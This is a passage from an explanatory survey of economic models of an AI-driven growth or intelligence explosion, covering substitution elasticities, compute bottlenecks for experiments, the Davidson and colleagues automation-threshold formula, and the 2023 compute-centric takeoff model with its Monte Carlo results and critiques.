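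For AI in factories and offices, these estimates at least come from the right setting. They measure how well extra work by machines makes up for a shortage of work by people, which is what σ represents in the cap formula. But they can also reflect firms redesigning production when wages rise so that machines take over more tasks, which is a rise in f in the formula. Consistent with this, estimates over longer periods tend to be higher. Forethought cites a 2003 hypothesis by Charles Jones that firms eventually invent production methods suited to whatever inputs have become abundant, which brings σ close to 1 in the long run. A model that already raises f each year should therefore use a short-run value of σ to avoid counting some of the automation twice.

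Applying the estimates to AI research is harder to justify. According to Forethought, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies by only about a factor of two in the underlying studies, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply research labour by several orders of magnitude. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not better ones. In a survey that Forethought mentions, eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one, and their median answer was a factor of six. This is a guess by a very small group, but no study of capital and labour in manufacturing addresses the question.

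### Computing for experiments

Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion argue that AI researchers have to run experiments to find out what works, and experiments need chips. Careful planning can somewhat reduce the computing they need, but once the experiments are as efficient as possible, more researchers cannot speed them up. As ideas get harder to find, each improvement needs more experiments, so progress on fixed hardware slows.

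Forethought quotes researchers at Epoch AI who made this argument using Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 and concluded that a software-only explosion would end before efficiency had improved tenfold. In Forethought's reconstruction of the calculation, which gives labour and computing equal weight, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could make progress only about six times as fast as today. The limit drops below three times if computing has two thirds of the weight, as in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

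Forethought considers any limit below ten implausible and thinks σ is probably between 0.83 and 1. It bases this judgement on conversations with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited help, such as stopping unpromising experiments early, optimising every part of the software and choosing better ideas to test. With equal weights, 100 times as much research labour makes progress 6 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and 10 times as fast if σ is 1. With 100,000 times as much labour, progress is 20 times as fast if σ is 0.83 and about 320 times as fast if σ is 1. On this view, fixed hardware would do little to slow the start of an explosion but could stop it later.

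A separate reply is that better software also reduces the computing that experiments need. If an improvement halves the computing that AI systems need, a company can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for an explosion goes back to λ > β. This would remove the bottleneck entirely only if software for experiments improves as quickly as software for running AI researchers.

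It also requires that experiments on models of a fixed ability stay informative. If researchers must test each idea at close to frontier scale, better software doesn't help, because companies use the same improvements to train larger frontier models. Forethought responds that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the number of possible frontier experiments has fallen over the past decade without an obvious slowdown in progress. This is a good argument against treating frontier experiments as essential, but weaker evidence about a world with fixed hardware, because total computing grew enormously over the same decade.

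Companies could ease the constraint by running smaller experiments. If results at a thousandth of frontier scale carry over reliably, a company can run a thousand times as many experiments. However, Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed gain like this does not change the condition for an explosion. It raises the limit once, and progress still slows when it reaches the new limit unless researchers keep learning to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments.

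Most of the evidence suggests that small tests are not good enough. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate that better algorithms raised training efficiency 1.5-fold a year at small scale but 2.5-fold at frontier scale. A laboratory that only ran small experiments would have missed much of the improvement. This agrees with the XLab team's findings, which Epoch AI published.

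Evidence on the choice of experiments is more encouraging. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which its Mythos Preview model made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025. Better decisions should mean fewer wasted experiments, but the comparison does not measure how much computing better decisions save.

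Forethought gives a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion despite these bottlenecks, where an explosion means that software alone improves effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. The range is wide because so little has been measured.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a version of Ho and Whitfill's randomised experiment that varies labour as well as computing, possibly using AI systems instead of additional people to reduce the cost. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. But a doubling is too small a change to reveal much about σ. With equal weights, twice the researchers would raise research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 41% if it is 1, a difference that few managers could judge. With 100 times the researchers, effort would roughly double if σ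 is 0.5 and rise tenfold if it is 1, but no manager has experienced a change that large.

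## Threshold formulas with point estimates

Without a reliable σ for research, a modeller can set σ to 1, the borderline case, and ask how much automation an explosion would then require. Davidson and colleagues (2026) do this with a model of the whole economy and find that growth becomes hyperbolic once AI performs about 13% of the tasks in every sector. They use a single value for each input instead of a distribution, so they find a threshold but do not estimate how likely the world is to cross it, or when.

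### Three kinds of research and an economy that buys chips

The model has one sector that produces goods and services and three that do research. The research sectors work on AI software (S), the quality of computer chips (H) and general technology (A), which raises productivity in the rest of the economy. Each research sector follows Jones's equation with its own λ and β, so each has its own returns to research (r_S, r_H and r_A).

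AI labour is the efficiency of software times the quality of chips times the number of chips. Progress in software or chips therefore adds AI workers to all four sectors at once. The economy also spends part of its output on chips, so higher output means more AI workers too. In each sector AI does a fraction f of the tasks, and with σ = 1 this gives

effective labour = (human labour)^(1−f) × (AI labour)^f

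With f at 13%, doubling AI labour raises effective labour by about 10%, and multiplying it by a thousand raises effective labour about 2.5-fold. Effective labour has no upper limit, however scarce human workers become.

### The explosion condition

Suppose AI labour rises by 1%, and follow the increase around the economy until it comes back as more AI labour.

In goods production, effective labour rises by f_Y%. Output at first rises by less, because labour is only one input, but the extra output allows more investment in buildings and machines until output has also risen by f_Y%. The number of chips rises in proportion to output. In software research, effort rises by f_S%, which eventually improves software by f_S × r_S%. Likewise, chip quality improves by f_H × r_H%. General technology improves by f_A × r_A%. Investment magnifies the effect of this improvement, so output rises by f_A ×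 r_A% divided by labour's share of income.

Adding these up gives the new AI labour that results from the original 1%. If the total is more than 1%, each trip around the economy produces a larger increase than the one before, and growth is hyperbolic. The condition is

f_Y + f_S r_S + f_H r_H + f_A r_A/(labour share) > 1

The left-hand side can serve as a score for how close an economy is to the threshold. Davidson and colleagues take r_H = 5 and r_A = 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues, and set labour's share at 0.6. For software they round to 1. An earlier version of the work, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2025), in *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?*, lists 0.825 for computer chess and about 1.3 for other software. With these values the condition becomes

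f_S + 5 f_H + 0.53 f_A + f_Y > 1

The 2025 slides also check an economy without AI, where only capital can accumulate and feed back into research. They give capital a weight of 0.4 in production and 0.1 in research, and set the idea difficulty β at 3.4. In the terms used here, that economy scores about 0.05, which fits with investment in ordinary machines never having caused explosive growth.

For simplicity, the slides assume that capital wears out completely after one use. The 2026 paper drops this assumption and proves that the rate of wear doesn't affect whether growth explodes. The proof adapts a method from Jones's note *A.I., Automation, and Explosive Growth* (2026), which contains a proof that ChatGPT 5.2 Pro wrote to replace a faulty one in Aghion, Jones and Jones's chapter. Intuitively, wear removes a fixed proportion of the capital stock each year, and this loss becomes negligible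 once the stock is multiplying fast enough.

### How much automation is enough

| Where AI performs tasks | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|
| All four sectors equally | 13% |
| Software and chip research only | 17% |
| Chip research only | 20% |
| Software research only | about 100% |

The last row covers the software intelligence explosion. When nothing else is automated, the condition reduces to f_S × r_S > 1, so if r_S is exactly 1, even full automation brings the product only to 1. Ho and Whitfill's estimate of 1.89 for language models would lower the automation threshold to 53%. At the chess value of 0.83, no amount of automation would meet the condition.

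Chip research has much more weight than the other rows. Automating 1% of its tasks adds as much to the score as automating 5% of the tasks in goods production. In a column for World Commerce Review, the same four economists give this ratio as about ten, but their published values imply five. Ten is roughly the ratio between chip research and research on general technology.

The column also estimates that long-run growth would double at an automation share of 8%, well below the threshold. An economy that scores below 1 still amplifies growth, because each increase in AI labour produces a further, smaller one. If the human workforce grows at a steady rate, the model's equations imply that long-run growth rises tenfold, to roughly the 30% a year that defines explosive growth, when AI performs about 12% of tasks. The long-run thresholds for explosive and hyperbolic growth are therefore almost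 the same in this model, although an economy could take a very long time to approach its long-run growth rate.

### Changing the inputs by hand

The condition is a simple sum that anyone can check with a calculator. The table compares the economy-wide threshold with a scenario that Davidson and colleagues also simulate, in which AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in every other sector. The sum for this scenario is 1 + 0.05 × (5 + 0.53 + 1), or 1.33.

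| Change to the inputs | Economy-wide threshold | Score with full software automation, 5% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 1.33 |
| r_H = 2 | 22% | 1.18 |
| r_H = 1 | 28% | 1.13 |
| r_S = 0.83 | 14% | 1.16 |
| r_S = 0.32 | 15% | 0.65 |
| r_S = 0.83 and r_H = 1 | 30% | 0.96 |

The 13% threshold depends mostly on the returns to chip research (r_H) and barely changes with the returns to software (r_S). In the scenario with full software automation, the returns to software matter more. The score would be 1.08 even if r_H were zero, and it stays above 1 until r_S falls to about 0.67.

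Luk, an economist at the Hong Kong Monetary Authority, made the point about chips in *Discussion of "Is automating AI research enough for a growth explosion?"* (2025), his comments on the slides at a conference in Hong Kong. He calculated the 22% threshold for r_H = 2 and asked how stable r would be in future. The slides report no sign of falling returns in the history of Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

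Even if the returns were stable over time, 5 might not be the right number. The formula requires returns measured in computing per dollar, which determines how many AI workers a given budget can run, but Bloom and colleagues measured transistor density. If a doubling of density has delivered less than a doubling of computing per dollar, 5 is too high. Halving it to 2.5 raises the economy-wide threshold to 20%.

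The formula also leaves out the computing that software researchers need for experiments. Dividing r by three, as Ho and Whitfill do for fixed hardware, would overcorrect here, because this economy keeps buying more and better chips, and researchers can use some of them for experiments. If experiments get a weight of two thirds in the formula and a constant share of chips, the threshold for the uncorrected r_S, with software fully automated and 5% automation elsewhere, rises from 0.67 to about 1.22. Ho and Whitfill's estimate from publications (1.89) is above this threshold, but their estimate from OpenAI's spending and staff (0.96) is below it.

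However, only a little more automation is needed to bring the score back to 1. At an r_S of 0.96, AI would have to do slightly over 6% of the tasks in the other sectors instead of 5%. The main strength of the multi-sector argument is that software does not have to sustain an explosion alone, so returns that are too low in a software-only model may be enough when chips and investment contribute. But the argument also depends on AI doing useful work in chip research and the wider economy, which the software-only version does not require.

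### The six-year simulation

The condition contains no dates, so Davidson and colleagues also ran a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With full automation of software research and 5% automation elsewhere, the simulation reaches a singularity within six years.

A rough calculation shows where such a short time comes from. If all the feedback loops had the same idea difficulty β, Jones's equation would give

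years to singularity = 1/(g × β × (score − 1))

where g is the initial growth rate of AI labour, expressed as a continuously compounded rate. If AI labour starts by tripling each year (g = 1.1), about as fast as training efficiency has improved, and β is 0.5, a score of 1.33 gives about five and a half years. The formula is much simpler than the simulation, so the close agreement is partly luck, but it is useful for seeing what the date depends on.

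| Starting growth of AI labour | β | Score | Years to singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples each year | 0.5 | 1.33 | 5.6 |
| Triples each year | 0.5 | 1.16 | 12 |
| Triples each year | 0.5 | 1.03 | 61 |
| Triples each year | 0.1 | 1.33 | 28 |
| 3% a year | 0.5 | 1.33 | about 200 |

The economists write that an economy just above the threshold could take many decades to reach a singularity. The last row of the table shows that even an economy well above it may not get there quickly. If growth started at the pace of the ordinary economy, the explosion would take centuries. The six-year result relies on AI labour already growing very fast when the loops close. The date also depends on β, which is poorly known.

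The simulation implies rates of investment that its creators call unrealistic. Recent trends illustrate the difficulty. According to an Epoch AI figure in the World Commerce Review column, the world's stock of AI computing has doubled every seven months since 2022. Six more years at that pace would multiply it about 1,250-fold. If chips improved twofold every two years, better chips would account for a factor of eight, and the remaining factor of about 150 would have to come from buying more chips. An economy growing at 3% a year expands by only a fifth over the same period. Much faster growth would help pay for the chips, but it would have to come before most of them arrived. An appendix to the 2026 paper contains a slower calibration, and the six-year figure is better treated as an illustration than a central forecast.

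The equations also let a better chip design add to AI labour immediately, but in practice a company must first build factories and equipment. The 2025 slides list this "time to build" among the model's omissions. According to Ord, redesigning the software around a model takes seconds, designing a better training method takes months, and developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest features on today's chips, takes decades. The chip sector, which has the largest coefficient in the formula, therefore contains some of the slowest loops.

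Removing chip research from the six-year scenario lowers the score from 1.33 to 1.08, and the rough formula then gives about 24 years. Removing it entirely is an extreme assumption, since some improvements in chip design need no new manufacturing process and could arrive in a year or two. Still, the result suggests that a singularity within six years requires chip research to produce gains quickly.

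Ord describes a 1985 model of an explosion driven by faster chips, in which the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff assumes that AI supplies the labour behind Moore's law. The first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The digital researchers then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on, leading to a singularity after four years. Ord objects that each new generation of chips takes some minimum time to produce, so growth could accelerate for a while but not reach a singularity. Davidson and colleagues' equations include no minimum production time, so they cannot be used to distinguish a true singularity from a long period of acceleration.

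### Tasks that cannot replace one another

Setting σ to 1 favours an explosion more than any other assumption in the model. It keeps f, the weight of AI labour in the formula for effective labour, at 13% however abundant AI workers become. When σ is below 1, the tasks left to humans become a bottleneck, and the weight of AI labour falls as AI labour grows. With σ at 0.5, automating 13% of tasks can never raise effective labour by more than about a third.

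Davidson and colleagues find that growth can still explode if automation advances fast enough, because each newly automated task restores some of the weight that AI labour has lost. With the constant-elasticity function from the previous section, automation is fast enough when it holds AI labour's weight constant. This requires the ratio of automated to human tasks, f/(1−f), to grow in proportion to AI labour raised to the power 1−σ. With σ = 0.5, a hundredfold increase in AI labour requires a tenfold increase in that ratio. The table starts from 13% automation, with AI and human workers spread evenly over the tasks.

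| Growth in AI labour | AI's weight if automation stays at 13% (σ = 0.5) | Automation needed to keep the weight at 13% (σ = 0.5) | Automation needed to keep the weight at 13% (σ = 0.83) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 13% | 13% |
| 100-fold | 0.15% | 60% | 25% |
| 1,000-fold | 0.015% | 83% | 33% |
| 1,000,000-fold | almost zero | 99.3% | 62% |

AI labour grows without limit on the way to a singularity, so for any σ below 1 the share of automated tasks has to approach 100% before the singularity date. The 13% is therefore only a starting point. If an economy automated 13% of its tasks and stopped, growth would accelerate briefly and then fade. Whether automation can stay ahead of the bottlenecks depends on how quickly AI gains new abilities and how quickly firms adopt them, but the condition includes neither of these speeds.

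Bottlenecks affect the six-year scenario differently because software research is fully automated there and has no human tasks to slow it. Automation stays at 5% in the other sectors, so with σ below 1 their contribution of 0.33 would shrink towards zero as AI labour multiplied. The score would fall gradually from 1.33 to 1.00, and the long-run outcome would again depend on whether r_S is above or below 1. Chips and investment would still have given the economy a boost, perhaps a large one, before their contribution faded.

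The 2025 slides cite one piece of contrary evidence, a 2024 study by Aum and Shin that finds software and labour to be substitutes (σ above 1). The study covers software that firms already use. Luk raises a further bottleneck, from demand. If people keep wanting care and company from other humans, and buy about as much of it whatever the price, these services will take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. This effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, would slow measured growth even if AI could technically do the work.

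### Automation as an assumption

The user of the formula also has to supply the f terms. In the model, automation does not respond to wages, profits or the quality of AI, and the slides list such a response, which they call "endogenous automation", among the gaps. The slides also leave out the costs of expanding quickly, learning by doing, and the effect of competition on what firms choose to research. Luk similarly asks what would motivate firms to innovate.

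He also asks how the result fits with much less dramatic forecasts. Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise total factor productivity by about 0.7% over ten years, and William Nordhaus concluded in 2021 that a singularity was not near and that any date for one was perhaps a century away. These forecasts do not directly contradict the threshold, because AI could add very little to productivity for ten years while automation stays low or spreads slowly, as computers did for a long time, and the economy could still cross the threshold later. But one can infer little about the near future from the 13% figure without a separate forecast of automation.

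In their slides, Davidson and colleagues ask why automating agriculture did not cause an explosion, given that tractors produced more food, more food supported more people, and more people invented better tractors. One of their answers is that it may have helped to start one, since the condition describes whether an economy is on track for an explosion, not how soon it arrives. They also suggest that diminishing returns are stronger in agriculture than in software and chips, and that other limits outside the model may have intervened. The crop data support the point about diminishing returns. With an r of 0.14 to 0.4 for yields, even complete automation of crop research would have added at most 0.4 to the score.

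Korinek did this work at the University of Virginia. He now leads research on the economics of transformative AI at the Anthropic Institute, part of a company with a commercial interest in the subject. In the World Commerce Review column, he and his co-authors call their finding "a statement about possibility". To turn it into a probability, a modeller would need distributions for the three values of r and for σ, and a forecast of how automation advances in each sector.

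## The compute-centric takeoff model of 2023 and its Monte Carlo runs

The 13% threshold yields a forecast only when combined with a timetable for automation. Davidson, who helped derive the threshold, had already built a model that produces such a timetable in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In the model, the share of tasks that AI can perform depends on the effective compute of the largest training run. Davidson defines takeoff as the time between the point at which AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and the point at which it could take over all of them. The model's median estimate is about three years.

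A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that takes place in the brain. Davidson weights each task by its economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" automate a task if firms could profitably make the change within a year and there are enough chips to replace everyone who does the task. Takeoff therefore measures what AI could do, whether or not firms have adopted it. At the 20% mark, AI would add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output if firms used it wherever it was profitable.

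### From computing to automation

The central input is the training requirement, the amount of computing needed, using 2020 algorithms, to train AI that can do every cognitive task. Davidson's best guess is 10^36 floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, which is more than 300 billion times the largest training run at the time. He adapted his distribution for this input from Bio Anchors, a 2020 report in which Ajeya Cotra estimated the requirement by comparison with the human brain.

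Davidson's best guess is that AI that can do only 20% of the tasks needs 10,000 times less computing than AI that can do all of them. That is a gap of four orders of magnitude, and he considers anything from one to eight plausible. If the gap is narrow, automation proceeds quickly, and AI that can do all the tasks arrives soon after AI that can do 20% of them.

The evidence on the gap is indirect. GPT-3's training run was about 300 times as large as GPT-2's, and Davidson guesses that crossing the gap might take two more improvements of that size, or about five orders of magnitude. Comparisons of brain size with IQ suggest only one or two. Language models seemed likely to master some benchmarks with about four orders of magnitude less compute than others. If AI can learn a fifth of the tasks from short exercises but needs exercises lasting weeks or months for the rest, the gap is more than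 five orders of magnitude.

The effective compute of the largest training run is the product of software efficiency, computing per dollar and dollars spent. All three grow with investment, which speeds up when investors "wake up" to AI's potential. In the model, this happens once AI can readily automate 6% of tasks. World spending on AI chips then doubles every three years, the people and equipment in hardware research grow by 17% a year instead of 4%, and the software research workforce grows by 25% a year instead of 20%. The model uses Jones's equation to convert research into progress, with returns (r) of 5 for hardware and about 1.25 for software.

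With human investment alone, effective compute would grow about fivefold a year after the wake-up, because developers could use a rising share of the world's chips for a single training run. Once that share stopped rising, growth would slow to about 2.5-fold a year. Growth over the two phases averages about threefold a year, so crossing four orders of magnitude takes about eight years. The full model, which includes delays and bottlenecks that this calculation omits, gives 12 years.

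AI's own work shortens this to five years. As effective compute grows, AI takes over more tasks in software research, hardware research and the production of goods and services, which makes effective compute grow faster. With σ at 0.67, automating half of the tasks multiplies output by between two and eight.

Some tasks always require physical capital, which neither people nor AI can replace. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI labour without extra equipment would raise world output only about sixfold and the pace of hardware research about a hundredfold. In software research, the computing power used for experiments plays the role of capital. The model leaves out AI's contribution to general research, a feedback loop that the later four-sector model includes.

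### Ten thousand runs

Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets users change the model's inputs on a web page and reports a Monte Carlo study of 10,000 draws. Davidson chose a conservative value, a best guess and an aggressive value for each input, with aggressive values tending to produce a faster takeoff. For most inputs, half the draws come from a log-uniform distribution between the conservative value and the best guess, and half from one between the best guess and the aggressive value. The best guess is therefore the median, and no draw falls outside the two extremes.

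The draws are correlated. If spending on software research grows quickly in a run, spending on hardware research usually does too. Davidson thinks he made these correlations too strong, which would make very short and very long takeoffs too common, although the hard limits on each input have the opposite effect. The study also redrew inputs other than the training requirement whenever they implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research. This reduced the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude.

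A second study, labeled the aggressive run in the table, used a lower distribution for the training requirement, with a median of about 10^31 FLOP, and left the other distributions unchanged.

| Percentile | Year of full automation | Same, aggressive run | Takeoff (years) | Same, aggressive run | Years from 5% to 20% growth of world output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2025 | 2024 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
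| 10% | 2029 | 2027 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 2032 | 2028 | 1.2 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2033 | 2.9 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 80% | 2070 | 2044 | 7.6 | 3.9 | 6.6 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 2054 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 12.2 |
| 99% | 2100 or later | 2100 or later | 28.0 | 20.0 | 30.7 |

In the main study, AI becomes able to automate all cognitive tasks before 2100 in 89% of draws, and only those draws are used to calculate takeoff lengths. The median takeoff of 2.9 years is shorter than the five years from the best-guess inputs, partly because the median gap is narrower and partly because many draws make AI research easier to automate than other work. In those draws, AI is already doing much of the research when it reaches 20% of the wider economy. Measured from 20% to 100% of research tasks instead, the median takeoff is 4.3 years. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives slightly different medians,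 2045 for full automation and 3.6 years for takeoff, presumably from another version of the inputs.

Takeoff is "slow" in 74% of draws. Under the AI researcher Paul Christiano's 2018 definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, so a slow takeoff can still lead to explosive growth, and the 74% is not the share of draws without it.

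World output growth before full automation is more relevant to that question. Ten years before full automation, the median doubling time of world output is 21 years, which is ordinary growth of about 3% a year. Five years before, it is 8.4 years; two years before, 2.4 years; and one year before, 0.7 years. A doubling time of 2.4 years means growth of about 33% a year, so in the median case growth becomes explosive about two years before AI can do every cognitive task.

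Davidson thinks these growth rates are too high because the model has no delay between developing AI and using it. The 89% is therefore better evidence about what AI could do, given his inputs, than about how fast output would grow.

### Which inputs matter most

Davidson ranked the inputs by moving each from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The table lists the most important inputs for the length of takeoff in his order, with the sizes of some related effects. These effects come from separate calculations and involve changes of different sizes, so the rows are not directly comparable.

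| Rank | Input | Example of its effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Training requirement | Median 100,000 times lower: takeoff 1.7 years instead of 2.9 |
| 2 | Gap between 20% and 100% automation | Two orders of magnitude instead of four: 2–3 years instead of 8, without help from AI |
| 3 | Parallel-effort exponent (λ) | 0.1 instead of 0.7: full automation about 5 years later |
| 4 | Returns to software research | Faster past software progress than he assumed: full automation 2–5 years earlier |
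| 5 | How much easier AI research is to automate than other work | Allowing for this: median takeoff about 3 years instead of 4 |
| 6 | How far unautomated tasks hold back research | – |
| 7 | Scope for replacing training with longer thinking by AI | Including it: full automation about 5 years earlier |

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a survey of forecasting methods, similarly concludes that the assumed speed and ceiling of research automation "dominate the output".

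The training requirement ranks first among the inputs for its effect on the length of takeoff, but it affects dates much more. Lowering its median by five orders of magnitude brought full automation forward by almost ten years and shortened takeoff by just over one year. With a lower requirement, AI reaches each level of automation sooner, but the extra research possible at a given level depends mainly on λ, σ, the returns to research and the number of AI workers that the available chips can run. None of the explosion conditions in the earlier sections includes a training requirement. In the interactive version, changing the requirement usually changes the date of the sharp upward bend in software progress without removing the bend. Removing it takes something like a very low λ, or the conservative value for every input.

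The requirement affects takeoff mostly by limiting the gap. If full automation needs only a thousand times the effective compute of today's largest run, the gap cannot be wider than a factor of a thousand. With a low requirement, developers also reach 20% automation while their largest run still uses a small fraction of the world's chips. They can then cross much of the gap by using a larger fraction.

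For a given training requirement, a wider gap slows takeoff but brings full automation earlier, because AI that can do 20% of tasks arrives sooner and helps develop AI that can do the rest. Davidson found that narrowing the gap enough to shorten takeoff by two years delayed full automation by about three years.

This trade-off holds only if nothing else changes. Whatever makes the last tasks hard to automate might also make AI labour a poor substitute for human labour in research. Takeoff is slower and full automation comes later if the gap widens to seven orders of magnitude, σ for research falls from 0.67 to 0.44 and longer thinking cannot replace training.

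Varying one input at a time misses such combinations, and Epoch AI calls its own sensitivity analysis "superficial". *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, a review of Davidson's draft, recommends averaging each input's effect over many values of the others and testing the inputs in pairs.

### Objections to the model

The same review criticises the evidence for the gap, which should span all economically useful tasks, from the easiest for AI to the hardest. Comparisons within one skill, such as between beginners and champions at Go, reveal little about the distance between different skills. The reviewer also argues that several of Davidson's estimates are lower bounds. If one kind of evidence suggests a gap of at least two orders of magnitude and another suggests at least four, the combined estimate should be at least four, not the average of three. This is a persuasive argument for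 a wider gap and a slower takeoff.

Even so, the reviewer expected AI to arrive sooner and more suddenly than in the model. New techniques can give AI abilities that more computing with the old methods would not provide. An example is chain of thought, in which a language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Davidson acknowledged that the model cannot represent such jumps, except as a very narrow gap. He put the probability of a substantial jump around the human level at about 6%, and his probability of a takeoff lasting under a year was about ten percentage points higher than the one from the simulations.

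The reviewer also objects to how the model combines software with hardware. The model multiplies the two, so a better algorithm saves the same proportion of computing at every scale. But the transformer's saving over an older design, the LSTM, grows with scale. The reviewer calculates that going from runs of 10^24 FLOP to runs of 10^36 would multiply this saving by a further 150 or so. Three such advances would together add a factor of several million. That would bring full automation much closer, but the calculation extrapolates a trend from small experiments across 12 orders of magnitude.

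Delays matter more for whether growth explodes. The reviewer points out that a singularity requires the delay between inventing something and using it to shrink to zero, and Ord makes the same point about the time each turn of the loop takes. Davidson replies that delays should be short in AI research and chip production, where firms face fewer regulations and no distrustful customers. He accounts for part of the problem by using a smaller gap, and his personal estimates of takeoff time are generally about 30% longer than the simulated ones. This is a reasonable defence of the takeoff estimates, but not of the figures for world output, most of which comes from other industries.

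Other critics argue for later dates. One review gives five arguments for them and questions whether millions of AI researchers can work usefully in parallel. With the best-guess inputs, reducing λ from 0.7 to 0.1 delays full automation by about five years, and the delay is longer with conservative inputs. A λ of 0.1 is extreme, since doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress by only 7%. The estimate from computer chess was 0.39, but it comes from a small project, and the model applies λ to a far larger increase in research effort than anyone has observed.

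Davidson himself raises the strongest historical argument for a slow takeoff. AI took decades to progress from amateur to champion level at chess, Go and draughts, so it would be surprising if it crossed the human range in most valuable tasks within a few years. He replies that skill varies much less among people good enough to earn a living from a game than among all its players. Investment in game-playing programs also grew more slowly, and the programs did not help to improve themselves. Still, he thinks the question is very important and needs more research.

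The model's code contains a less obvious assumption. A fixed formula uses the gap between the requirements for 20% and full automation to calculate the requirement for every other level, including those below 20%. With the best-guess inputs, 5% automation needs about 4×10^30 FLOP. Suppose new evidence about the hardest tasks raises the requirement for full automation a thousandfold, to 10^39 FLOP, but leaves the requirement for 20% automation at 10^32. The formula then cuts the requirement for 5% automation by a factor of about 12. Rapid growth in AI investment begins about two and a half years earlier in the model, although the evidence had nothing to do with easy tasks.

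A different formula avoids this side effect and gives a takeoff of 11 years instead of 8.6 for the same inputs. Davidson defends the original formula by suggesting that if tasks are close together in difficulty above the 20% mark, they probably are below it too. This is plausible but hard to check.

The model also uses a fixed list of tasks, while real economies create new ones. Davidson suggests accounting for this by lowering σ and including future tasks in the training requirement. But the requirement then depends on which tasks exist when full automation arrives, so the user has to forecast part of the answer before running the model.

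### One author's distributions

Davidson also chose nearly all the distributions using his own judgement, and for the training requirement he relied on another forecaster's. The 10,000 runs therefore show only what follows from these beliefs. The model has 16 main inputs and about 50 minor ones, so an author who finds a result implausible has many opportunities to adjust it, perhaps without noticing.

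Davidson describes his probabilities as "still massively in flux" and invites readers to enter their own values. He also published a personal forecast for takeoff, with a median of 3 years and an 80% range from 0.3 to 20 years. The simulations give a narrower 80% range, from 0.8 to 12.5 years, so he trusted the model's median much more than its tails.

*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* proposes testing the model by starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with actual AI progress over the following ten years. The reviewer concedes that this would be a weak test, because Davidson probably chose some of the inputs to fit those years. Events since 2023 provide a better test.

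### The 2023 inputs after three years

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, judges that Cotra's premises were impressively accurate but her conclusion was about twenty years too late. According to a passage from it quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra and Davidson were both close on the willingness to spend and the price of computing, but far too low on algorithmic progress, which turned out to be 200% a year, or a threefold annual improvement.

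Davidson assumed that software efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, an improvement of about 32% a year, which he called conservative at the time. At that rate, better software alone would take 33 years to close a gap of four orders of magnitude. If efficiency tripled every year, it would take a little over eight years.

Research effort also grew much faster than the 20% a year he assumed. Ho and Whitfill estimate that OpenAI's grew about 3.2-fold a year. The faster progress therefore doesn't mean that the returns to software research are four times as high as he thought. Ho and Whitfill's estimates of r for language models, 0.96 and 1.89, are on either side of his 1.25. The observed progress implies that his dates are too late, but not that an explosion is more likely.

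His assumption about the supply of computing is also out of date. Under his figures for spending and chip prices, the amount of new AI computing initially grows about 1.6-fold a year after the wake-up, but the world's stock of AI computing has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In the median draw, investors do not wake up until 2036, more than a decade after the data-centre boom began.

A rough calculation shows how far the dates might move. If the physical computing in the largest training run has grown 3.7-fold a year since Davidson's report, in line with OpenAI's spending on computing from 2022 to 2025, and software efficiency has grown threefold a year, then effective compute has grown about 11-fold a year. At that pace, it would have passed 10^27 FLOP, a level Davidson thought too low for 20% automation, about two and a half years after the report. It would reach 10^32, his best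 guess for 20% automation, around 2030, compared with a median of 2038 in the 2023 simulations. Spending cannot keep growing that fast for long, so 2030 is on the early side for that requirement, but the requirement could be too high or too low.

The filter on current automation would also need to change. Davidson excluded draws in which AI could already automate more than 5% of AI research. This exclusion would be hard to defend now that OpenAI's coding agents run for three workdays for every workday a human works in its research organisation. The excluded draws had low training requirements for partial automation, often because the gap was wide. Including them would probably bring the dates forward and make takeoff slower.

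Newer models keep the basic approach. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025) groups Davidson's model and *GATE* with forecasts that start from the computing needed to train AI and add the effect of automated research. In *GATE review*, Greenblatt thinks that *GATE* better represents how revenue from AI pays for new chip factories. Davidson's model instead uses assumed growth rates before and after the wake-up.

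The AI Futures Model, a successor, adds an input for "research taste", or skill in choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (2026) reports 10,000 Monte Carlo simulations of this model, using distributions that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo set in August 2026. Once AI has taken over all coding, the simulated speed of takeoff depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves with effective compute.

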